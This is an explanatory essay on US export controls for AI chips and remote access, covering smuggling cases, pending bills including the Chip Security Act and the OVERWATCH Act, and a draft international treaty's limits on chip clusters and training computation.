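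It seems odd that officials will consider a Chinese company's request for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but still start from refusal if it wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia. The policy also relies heavily on Chinese buyers' promises about who will use the chips. The bureau says it will routinely check these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, which is a large commitment for goods inside China.

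The bureau expected about 100 extra licence applications a year. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had already stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. It had still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

### Checks at the factory

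One weak point of performance limits is that a factory such as TSMC's, which makes chips to other companies' designs, has to know whether a customer's chip exceeds the limits before shipping it. In 2023 the bureau told factories to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a "red flag" that a product probably needs a licence, whatever the customer claims.

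By January 2025 officials had found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the limits too. A customer could also order chips just under that count and have another company package them into a more powerful processor. Contracts sometimes barred the factory from studying the design, and a chip's speed is hard to work out even from the design. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the danger was "not hypothetical". A few months earlier, TSMC had cut off a Chinese customer, Sophgo, after investigators found a TSMC-made chip matching Sophgo's design inside a Huawei AI processor.

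The bureau responded by reversing the burden of proof. Factories and packaging firms must now presume that any chip made with an advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip unless it meets one of three conditions. The first is that a trusted company designed it. The bureau listed 33 approved designers, including Apple, Nvidia and Boeing, and accepted others headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries if they supplied information for the factory to report every quarter. The second is that the factory packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The third is that one of 24 approved packaging firms confirms that the chip is under the same limit. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

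Transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP because it includes every transistor, whatever its function. But the factory and the packaging firm can together check it without trusting the customer, and they know which manufacturing process they used. The bureau used the lists to let harmless chips through. Without the lists, phone makers would have had a problem, because large phone processors are made in the same factories. The bureau announced the arrangement days after the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader plan to license AI chips worldwide.

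### Smuggling

Buyers also get chips illegally, using foreign subsidiaries and shell companies and sending the chips through third countries. In November 2025 prosecutors charged people with smuggling chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The prosecutors said the group had delivered 400 A100s, and that investigators had stopped two more shipments, one of ten servers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s.

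Other cases are much larger. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people over American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to a Chinese-language report, Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). At $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 83,000 H100s. The real number was probably lower because servers contain other parts, but it would still be enough for a cluster of the size used to train leading models.

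The office of Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that had each handled deals of more than $100 million (Mangalorean, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). Some of the chips reached military research institutes. A House committee had concluded that DeepSeek developed its model with restricted Nvidia chips (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In autumn 2026, Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

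These are charges and allegations, and they cover only smuggling that someone noticed, so they don't establish what share of China's AI computing is smuggled. But they show that the limits restrict supply enough for people to take serious legal risks to get around them, and that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware can apparently change hands before anyone stops it.

Under Rounds's bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, someone whose information leads to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines. The bureau would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The Senate passed the bill and sent it to the House.

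### The Chip Security Act

A second bill, the Chip Security Act, would make advanced AI chips easier to find after export. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on them, so that officials can tell whether somebody has diverted them. Manufacturers would have to report credible information about diversion. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026.

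The strictest mechanism under discussion is a location signal, or ping. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives two thousandths of a second after the message was sent, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer as long as the chip holds a secret key that nobody else can copy.

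In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him otherwise. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

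Nvidia's later conduct partly supports him. In late 2026 it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. That makes it hard to call such tracking "infeasible", at least for customers who cooperate. A requirement in a sales contract is less effective against a buyer who intends to resell the machines.

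Opponents also fear that the bill would reduce American firms' exports. Three security companies told Congress that reliable tracking would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets. They develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit, but their argument is plausible, since officials refuse some sales to third countries because they can't tell where the chips will end up.

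Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that the March version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits of the buyer's site. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objected to deadlines of a year or more. The same text does require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification", so the department could probably insist on strict checks if it wanted them, but it could also settle for an occasional inventory.

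### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would take some of the decisions away from the president. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, six days after the H200 rule took effect. Chips above the lower of its two performance thresholds would need a licence, and chips above the higher one couldn't go to countries of concern at all. According to Eastland, the plan by December was to block Blackwell-level chips for at least 18 months.

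The bill as introduced would also require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. But a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would generally need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale that the president wanted.

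David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post arguing that the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. Brian Mast, the bill's Republican sponsor, compared it to the controls on arms sales. He said Nvidia could sell as many chips as it liked if the issue were "war games on Xbox", but that the issue was the future of war. The two men disagree more about who should decide on sales than about the chips, since Trump has also said that China shouldn't get Blackwell.

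In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to include both bills in the annual defence act. Neither was yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century. The OVERWATCH text also covers Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad, which a Commerce Department rule began restricting in November.

### What companies said about the limits themselves

Companies had been complaining since 2022 about the work of complying as well as about lost sales. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the first rule affected tens of millions of components and other items, each of which needed marking or analysis. The bureau denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the formula. It also substituted nine named entries for a catch-all phrase covering anything else that met the chip limits.

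Companies also asked for more notice before rules took effect. The bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. In the 1990s, by contrast, the waiting periods applied to loosening the limits, and companies wanted them shorter.

In response to the complaint that foreign products would fill the gap, the bureau said it shared the concern about acting alone and meant to keep the controls focused. Its position was stronger than its predecessors' had been with desktop computers, because its rules could apply to foreign factories that relied on American tools. That advantage shrinks as China learns to build the tools itself, and the limits give China a strong reason to do so.

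## The November 2026 US rule on renting AI chips

Under the limits described so far, a Chinese company couldn't buy H100s, but it could apparently rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology. From 2023 a Chinese firm needed a licence to put its own restricted chips in a data centre abroad. But if a Malaysian company owned the chips and a Chinese customer logged in from Shanghai, apparently nobody needed a licence.

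The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance trained language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites Nikkei Asia for an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh does not explain how the figures were calculated, so they are only a rough guide.

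The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while officials collect comments until January 19, 2027. Its main addition to the export regulations, section 744.24, requires a licence for AI chips going to a foreign data centre that supplies a lot of computing to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

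Following an executive order, the bureau now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new term doesn't limit the rule to superintelligent systems.

### How the test works

Suppose a company in Norway wants to buy 2,000 H100s and rent 800 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Whether the supplier needs a licence depends on the chips, what the supplier knows, how much computing the customer gets and who owns the customer.

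Section 744.24 covers the chips in entry 3A090, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately. The chips are still covered when they are put into a foreign-made server. The H100 is covered, but the H20 presumably isn't, because it falls just below the published limits and officials restricted its sale to China by letter. If the H20 isn't covered, a Chinese company could rent any number of them abroad without using up its allowance.

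The supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, of how the data centre will use the chips. In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier with strong suspicions can't skip the licence just because it lacks proof.

The threshold is more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all the chips. Officials count only the computing that the restricted customers can use. The 800 H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million (800 × 15,832), so the deal is over the threshold. If the customers could use only 757 H100s, the deal would be just under it, whatever the Norwegian company did with the rest.

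It is less clear what happens if ten Chinese firms rent 100 H100s each. The bureau's preamble refers to computing both for "an entity" and for "companies". The second wording suggests adding the ten firms' computing together, which would give 15.8 million TPP and require a licence. The law firm Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes the limit as applying to "a" company and advises operators to keep a running total for each customer group.

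Splitting the chips between Norway and Finland wouldn't avoid the limit if the two sites are "linked data centers". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers sites networked to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A digital link is enough. A customer who rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated operators probably stays under the limit, although training one model across both sites would be slower and harder.

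A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, so the customer in the example can be restricted even though it is in Singapore. About two dozen countries are arms-embargoed, including China, Russia and Iran.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau also means the test to cover customers from unrestricted countries that act as middlemen by training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. Read literally, this could include a Japanese developer that rents 1,000 H100s and has one business customer in Beijing. Officials may not intend to go that far, but a cautious supplier would have to ask about such customers.

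Finally, the Norwegian company might buy the chips for local customers and sign the Chinese customer a year later. The bureau treats that change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips haven't moved. The data centre's owner or operator then needs a licence, even if the owner had no part in the original import. Suppliers who ship covered chips without a licence must warn recipients about this requirement in writing.

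The bureau will review applications case by case, whereas it still expects to refuse most sales of these chips to Chinese companies. A Chinese firm therefore has a better chance of getting permission to rent a B200 in Norway than to own one there.

A customer needs no permission under this section to rent an AI chip in Virginia. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, the section restricts exports and transfers abroad, and a chip in an American data centre hasn't been exported. Officials can probably monitor an American building more easily than one in Johor, but the computing is just as useful to the customer in either place.

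### What 12 million TPP can do

Because the threshold is measured in TPP, fewer chips are needed to exceed it as chips get faster. It takes 758 of Nvidia's H100s, 334 B200s, or 223 of the newer B300s. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks are enough.

At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 758 H100s perform:

758 × 989 trillion × 0.5 = 3.75 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Dividing the size of a training run by that speed gives the time it would take:

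| Total training computation | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 31 days |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (estimate for DeepSeek-R1) | About 4 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 10 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 8.5 years |

Training at 8 bits could roughly halve these times, but a company that stays under the threshold still can't train a leading model in a reasonable time, since developers use 10,000 chips or more for that. It could train a smaller model, fine-tune an existing one (train it a bit further for a particular job), or serve a finished model to many users.

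The clusters that worried US officials are well above the threshold. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 total 32 million TPP. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total about 83 million if they are B200s, nearly seven times the threshold. MIRI's draft treaty sets a much lower limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

One weakness is that TPP measures speed, while the scale of training depends on speed multiplied by time. A customer with 757 H100s could run them for a year and perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without triggering the rule. A customer who wanted 800 H100s for one day would exceed the threshold but could perform only 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, about 350 times less. A limit on chip-hours would track training more closely. However, a supplier has to decide before the sale, when it can estimate how many chips a customer will get but not how long the customer will use them.

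### The exemption for recommender systems

Section 744.24 applies regardless of what the customer does with the chips, except for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video in a feed or suggests products to shoppers. The bureau says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could help Chinese shopping and social media companies a great deal, since they run such systems on a huge scale.

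According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a tool qualifies for the exemption only if it is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to sort through commercial goods, services or content, or to recommend them to users. It must work from users' behaviour, their past transactions or the attributes of the items. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify. A shop's recommender would presumably lose the exemption if it also generated a sentence explaining each suggestion.

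To use the exemption, the supplier has to tell the bureau who the customer is, how much TPP the customer gets and what checks the supplier made. It can be hard to confirm from outside what the customer uses the chips for, because the same chip can rank videos and train a language model. The data centre's operator might notice the difference in network traffic or power use, but the exemption mostly relies on what the customer says.

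Katten also found that the rule's preamble contradicts the regulation. In the preamble, the bureau writes that data centres already serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, while the regulation exempts them with no such deadline. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Licences for five more countries

The bureau now separately requires suppliers to get a licence to send any covered chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it thinks the risk of diversion is too high. This applies even to one chip for a local hospital. Officials will consider how well the country cooperates with them and enforces export controls. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and sending these chips to about 45 countries now requires a licence.

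Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the supplier reports monthly on the chips, their TPP, the parties and the destination. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia. But it is not exempt from section 744.24, so it would still need a licence before renting 800 of those H100s to Alibaba.

The bureau also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. Officials will consider restricting imports from those countries, requiring licences for more chips, or downgrading the countries' status under American export rules. This gives governments such as Malaysia's a reason to police their own data centres.

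The January 2025 presumption treats an advanced chip as a restricted data-centre chip, but some chip designers could avoid it by having the factory or packaging firm verify the transistor count. The new rule also closes this option to designers with a location or parent in the five countries or several other groups of countries, unless the bureau approves or authorises them. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorized", so any that officials haven't already approved face immediate disruption.

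### Customer checks and the 90-day deadline

Enforcement starts with the supplier and involves no device on the chip. The supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers and be able to show the bureau what it learned. The screening must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies from the restricted countries. This is broader than the headquarters test because the bureau wants to catch Chinese firms that spin off a subsidiary to get around the rule.

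If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, the bureau treats that as a red flag. The supplier is then presumed to have "knowledge" and needs a licence unless it can resolve the problem first. Without this presumption, both sides would have an incentive to keep quiet.

The arrangement gives suppliers power over a data centre that wants next year's chips, but less over one that already has all the chips it needs. The operator also earns rent from the customers it screens. The location software discussed for smuggled chips wouldn't solve this, since it could confirm that a server is in Jakarta but not who is logged in.

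Data centres that already supplied "significant" computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The bureau didn't define "significant" here, but it probably means the same 12 million TPP. An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale couldn't identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), it is also unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but doesn't get a licence.

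### The AI Diffusion Rule it replaced

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration had announced on January 13, 2025. Companies were to start complying in May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it didn't issue a replacement for 18 months.

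The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, but made exceptions for most of the trade. It sorted countries into tiers, with easier treatment for close allies. Approved data-centre operators could build abroad without a licence for each sale. A low-volume exception let each small buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per year, or about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold.

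The Diffusion Rule also controlled model weights, the trained parameters of a model. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold was about 25 times the estimated number of operations used to train DeepSeek-R1.

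Officials wanted to control model weights as well as chips because a rival that obtains a trained model's weights can skip the training. The control mainly affected developers who wanted to run their own models in foreign data centres, since anyone who steals weights won't apply for a licence.

The two rules would have caught different things:

| Case | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
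| 5,000 H100s for a bank in a middle-tier country, with no Chinese users | Licence, unless the operator had approval | No licence, unless the country is one of the 45 or so that need one |
| 1,000 H100s for a company in the same country that rents them to a Chinese firm | Probably none, because the order is under the low-volume limit | Licence |
| Weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, sent abroad | Licence | None |
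| Weights of an open model, which anyone can download | None | None |

The newer rule is much narrower for ordinary buyers but stricter on rentals to Chinese firms. It drops all controls on model weights, although the government can still act against particular models. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that in 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

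### Disputes over the rule

Many lawyers first question whether the bureau has the authority to do this. In 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations. It later backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have authorised it to regulate remote access. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that officials thought they needed a new law. The House passed the bill, but it hasn't become law.

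The bureau can answer that it is regulating chips, which it has long been able to do, and that licence conditions on their use are not new. This argument works well for new sales but is weaker for chips already installed, where officials have to call a new rental contract a "transfer" of hardware that nobody has moved. The defence bill that congressional leaders agreed on in December could settle part of the question, since its text also covers remote use.

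Companies are more alarmed by the bureau's new interpretation of an existing rule. Since 2023 they have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The bureau now says this always covered data centres where such a company used more than half of the computing, and it invites anyone who broke the rule to report themselves. Under this reading, the size of the data centre doesn't matter. One with 100 H100s that rents 60 to a Chinese firm would break the rule, though 60 H100s total only about 950,000 TPP.

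National Law Review ridiculed the idea that the ban had always existed without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". The companies seem to have the better argument, given the advice of 2009 and 2014 and the bureau's support for a bill to change the law.

Officials may also have disagreed about the rule. The bureau's announcement (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency press release. WilmerHale read this wording as evidence of a split within the government.

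It is too early to know how much computing power Chinese developers will lose because of the rule. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If they rented those chips abroad, the rule could hurt them badly, but it would do little about chips already smuggled into China. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, while other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software.

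## A draft treaty's limits on chip clusters and training

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, or other AI chips of equal capacity, to keep them in a facility that inspectors can enter. The owner could keep running existing AI models there but couldn't train a large new one. The limit would apply to everyone in the countries that join, including American companies. It is about 47 times lower than the limit in the November 2026 rule, which lets a Chinese company rent 757 H100s abroad before the supplier needs a licence.

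The draft treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) until people know how to do it safely, which the authors think could take decades. Article I bans developing ASI. Because nobody knows how close current AI is to ASI, the article also bans activities that "materially advance" towards it, and later articles set numerical limits for some of those activities. A separate part restricts research into methods that would let developers do more with fewer chips. The authors concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet and describe many of their numbers as guesses.

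### The council and the technical body

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. So the two governments would have to bring nearly every other country into the treaty, using sanctions if necessary.

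Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, collect chip registers and update the technical definitions. Its director-general could change the training limits or the cluster limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. In 1999 American officials had to wait six months to loosen a computer limit that an Apple desktop had already crossed. The treaty's drafters worry instead about delays in tightening a limit, because AI could improve while governments are still discussing the change.

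The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body. The council also approves "challenge inspections", short-notice visits to a suspicious site. As Article III is worded, either government could apparently block an inspection of its own buildings. The draft partly makes up for this by having the United States and China check each other with their own satellites and intelligence services.

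Taiwan is another difficulty, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear safeguards there. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States.

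### How much training the treaty allows

The draft limits the total number of operations in a training run. It is stricter about further training of a finished model than about training a new one.

| Operations in the run | Training a new model | Further training of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
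| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, which implies roughly $10,000 for one of 10²². The European Union's AI Act and a California law on advanced models also use thresholds, of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP respectively, but only to decide which models create extra duties for their developers.

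A French start-up that wanted to spend $20,000 on training a small language model would first have to send the technical body its code, its training data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would then come to the data centre, and both would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either could refuse or demand changes. The technical body could ask for copies of the half-trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. The inspectors couldn't take any data away, but this is still a heavy procedure for a $20,000 project, because their time could easily cost more than the training.

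The treaty sets a separate limit for finished models because governments can't recall them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty would let people keep using these models and adjust them a little. It treats any training of a pre-treaty model as further training, so a company couldn't avoid the lower limit by claiming that its old model was still unfinished.

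The draft counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the total by counting an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. The definitions don't specify whether to add together several training runs of the same model that each stay under the limit. MIRI acknowledges that the method of counting FLOP still needs a more precise definition.

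### Self-driving cars and medicine

The technical body could exempt activities it considers safe. The draft names self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. An exemption could permit a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or make inspectors' approval the default for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Either council member could veto an exemption.

None of these exemptions is automatic, and the training rules don't define "medical technology". A model that finds tumours in scans is easy to classify, but a large language model that answers doctors' questions is much harder, because the training that teaches it medicine would probably also make it better at programming and planning. The November 2026 rule has a similar problem with its exemption for recommender systems, where a chip supplier mostly has to believe its customer. Inspectors under the treaty would at least see the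 code and the data before training started.

### What counts as a covered chip cluster

The hardware limit applies to a "covered chip cluster". This is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more memory than 16 H100s. In numbers, the limits are:

Capacity: 16 × 15,824 = 253,184 TPP

Memory: 16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

Exceeding either limit is enough. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work on a job together. That speed is about 3 gigabytes per second, which is slow compared with the 900 gigabytes per second between neighbouring H100s. It is still faster than internet connections outside data centres, so two neighbours with ordinary broadband wouldn't form a cluster by accident.

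H100s usually come in servers of eight. Three such servers in one building would make a covered cluster under Article II, which applies to clusters with "greater than" 16 H100-equivalents. Two servers have exactly 16, so Article II would not cover them, but they also fall outside Article V's exemption for clusters with "less than" 16. This small drafting gap leaves the status of a very common cluster size unclear.

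The September 2025 version of these definitions, *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, had only the limit on capacity. The drafters later added the memory limit to hinder illegal training. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of only 2,368, so under the capacity limit alone somebody could have kept 106 of them in a room. But each has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them exceed the limit of 1,280 gigabytes. The memory limit thus also covers the kind of chip that the American limits of 2023 did not, with slow arithmetic and plenty of memory.

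The draft defines AI chips loosely. The definition covers chips designed mainly for AI and may also cover others that can be "effectively" repurposed, with the details left to an unwritten annex. Gaming cards could therefore count. At a TPP of about 5,285 each, 48 RTX 4090s would just exceed the capacity limit. Read literally, the draft would require a large gaming café with that many of these cards to register with an international inspectorate, so the limit could affect more than AI laboratories. The technical body would presumably exempt the café, or the café could buy slower cards.

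### Why 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit the training limits. They assume that a hidden cluster would train at 8-bit precision, where an H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and would achieve half its peak speed:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = about 63 million seconds, or 2 years

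Somebody with the largest unmonitored cluster could reach the approval threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. The authors call the first feasible and the second "somewhat impractical". MIRI adds that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that someone might notice it.

Their comparison leaves out the limit on modifying finished models, which is 10²³ FLOP. At the same speed, 16 H100s would reach that limit in 73 days. An owner could therefore download a powerful existing model and modify it beyond the limit without holding enough chips to have to register. This seems a much more practical way to violate the treaty than training a model from scratch for two years.

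Few individuals would come near the limit, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but universities might. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, describes 16 H100s as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab. A lab that wanted 24 would have to put them in a monitored facility and use them remotely. Many researchers already rent computing remotely, though usually without inspectors monitoring it.

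Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set a lower limit than the draft treaty's 16. On the book's website, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* suggests a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s. They argue that too low a limit hampers a few people's interesting projects, while too high a limit kills everyone. That reasoning would also justify a limit of four, or one. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find, which makes a lower limit harder to enforce, but they leave open a later cut to eight.

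### The objection that 16 is far too low

The largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 16-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to complete one. Those runs didn't cause a catastrophe, so it seems excessive to ban clusters that would need many centuries to repeat one. A critic could argue for a limit of 64 H100s instead of 16, since anyone with 64 unmonitored H100s would still need about 50 years to reach the 2025 level, even if training methods became ten times more efficient.

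The drafters' first answer is that developers now train at 8 bits, which halves these times, but halving 2,000 years makes little difference. Their main answer is that they want to prevent runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, not just another run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower figure is 500 times smaller, and 64 H100s could reach it in six months.

The dispute is therefore mostly about the training limit. MIRI sets it so far below the largest models for several reasons. The computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year, or faster according to newer data, and MIRI imagines the treaty starting one to two years after the draft was written. By then, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be considerably better than one trained with the same amount in 2025. The best models of 2025 also seemed close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research by themselves. MIRI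 compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake hard.

The fog comparison is fair, but it doesn't show where to stop. MIRI admits that its limit is a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP, with the methods available when the treaty starts, isn't enough to train ASI. Someone who thinks the 2025 models left a wide margin of safety will find a limit of 16 chips absurdly strict. Others may worry that dangerous AI needs far less computation than anyone has assumed. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough, one H100 could train it in 28 hours, and no limit on clusters would help.

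### Registering the chips people already own

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find all its covered clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers and the links between them, and the country would have to update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, since a workshop might otherwise repair and sell it.

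Owners would keep their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, with cameras and inspectors added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of secure buildings. Owners couldn't split a large cluster into small ones to get under the limit.

Finding the chips is the hard part. Scher and colleagues estimate how long it would take to register clusters of each size, alongside the time such a cluster would need to reach each training limit:

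| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The paper predicts that officials would find each cluster of 100 to 10,000 chips just before it could finish a prohibited training run. That leaves little room for error, since a cluster of 1,000 chips found on day 13 could already have produced an illegal model.

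The estimates also conflict with the treaty's deadline. Countries must register every covered cluster within 120 days, but Scher and colleagues expect those with 16 to 100 H100s to take until the second year. Honest governments would therefore miss the deadline and be difficult to tell apart from a government that was hiding something. Scher and colleagues consider staged deadlines instead, starting with the largest data centres, but see a risk that the extra time would help a country build secret sites.

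Large clusters are easy to find because of their size and electricity use. The chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, which requires power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check for hidden data centres. But sixteen H100s fit in a cupboard and draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars.

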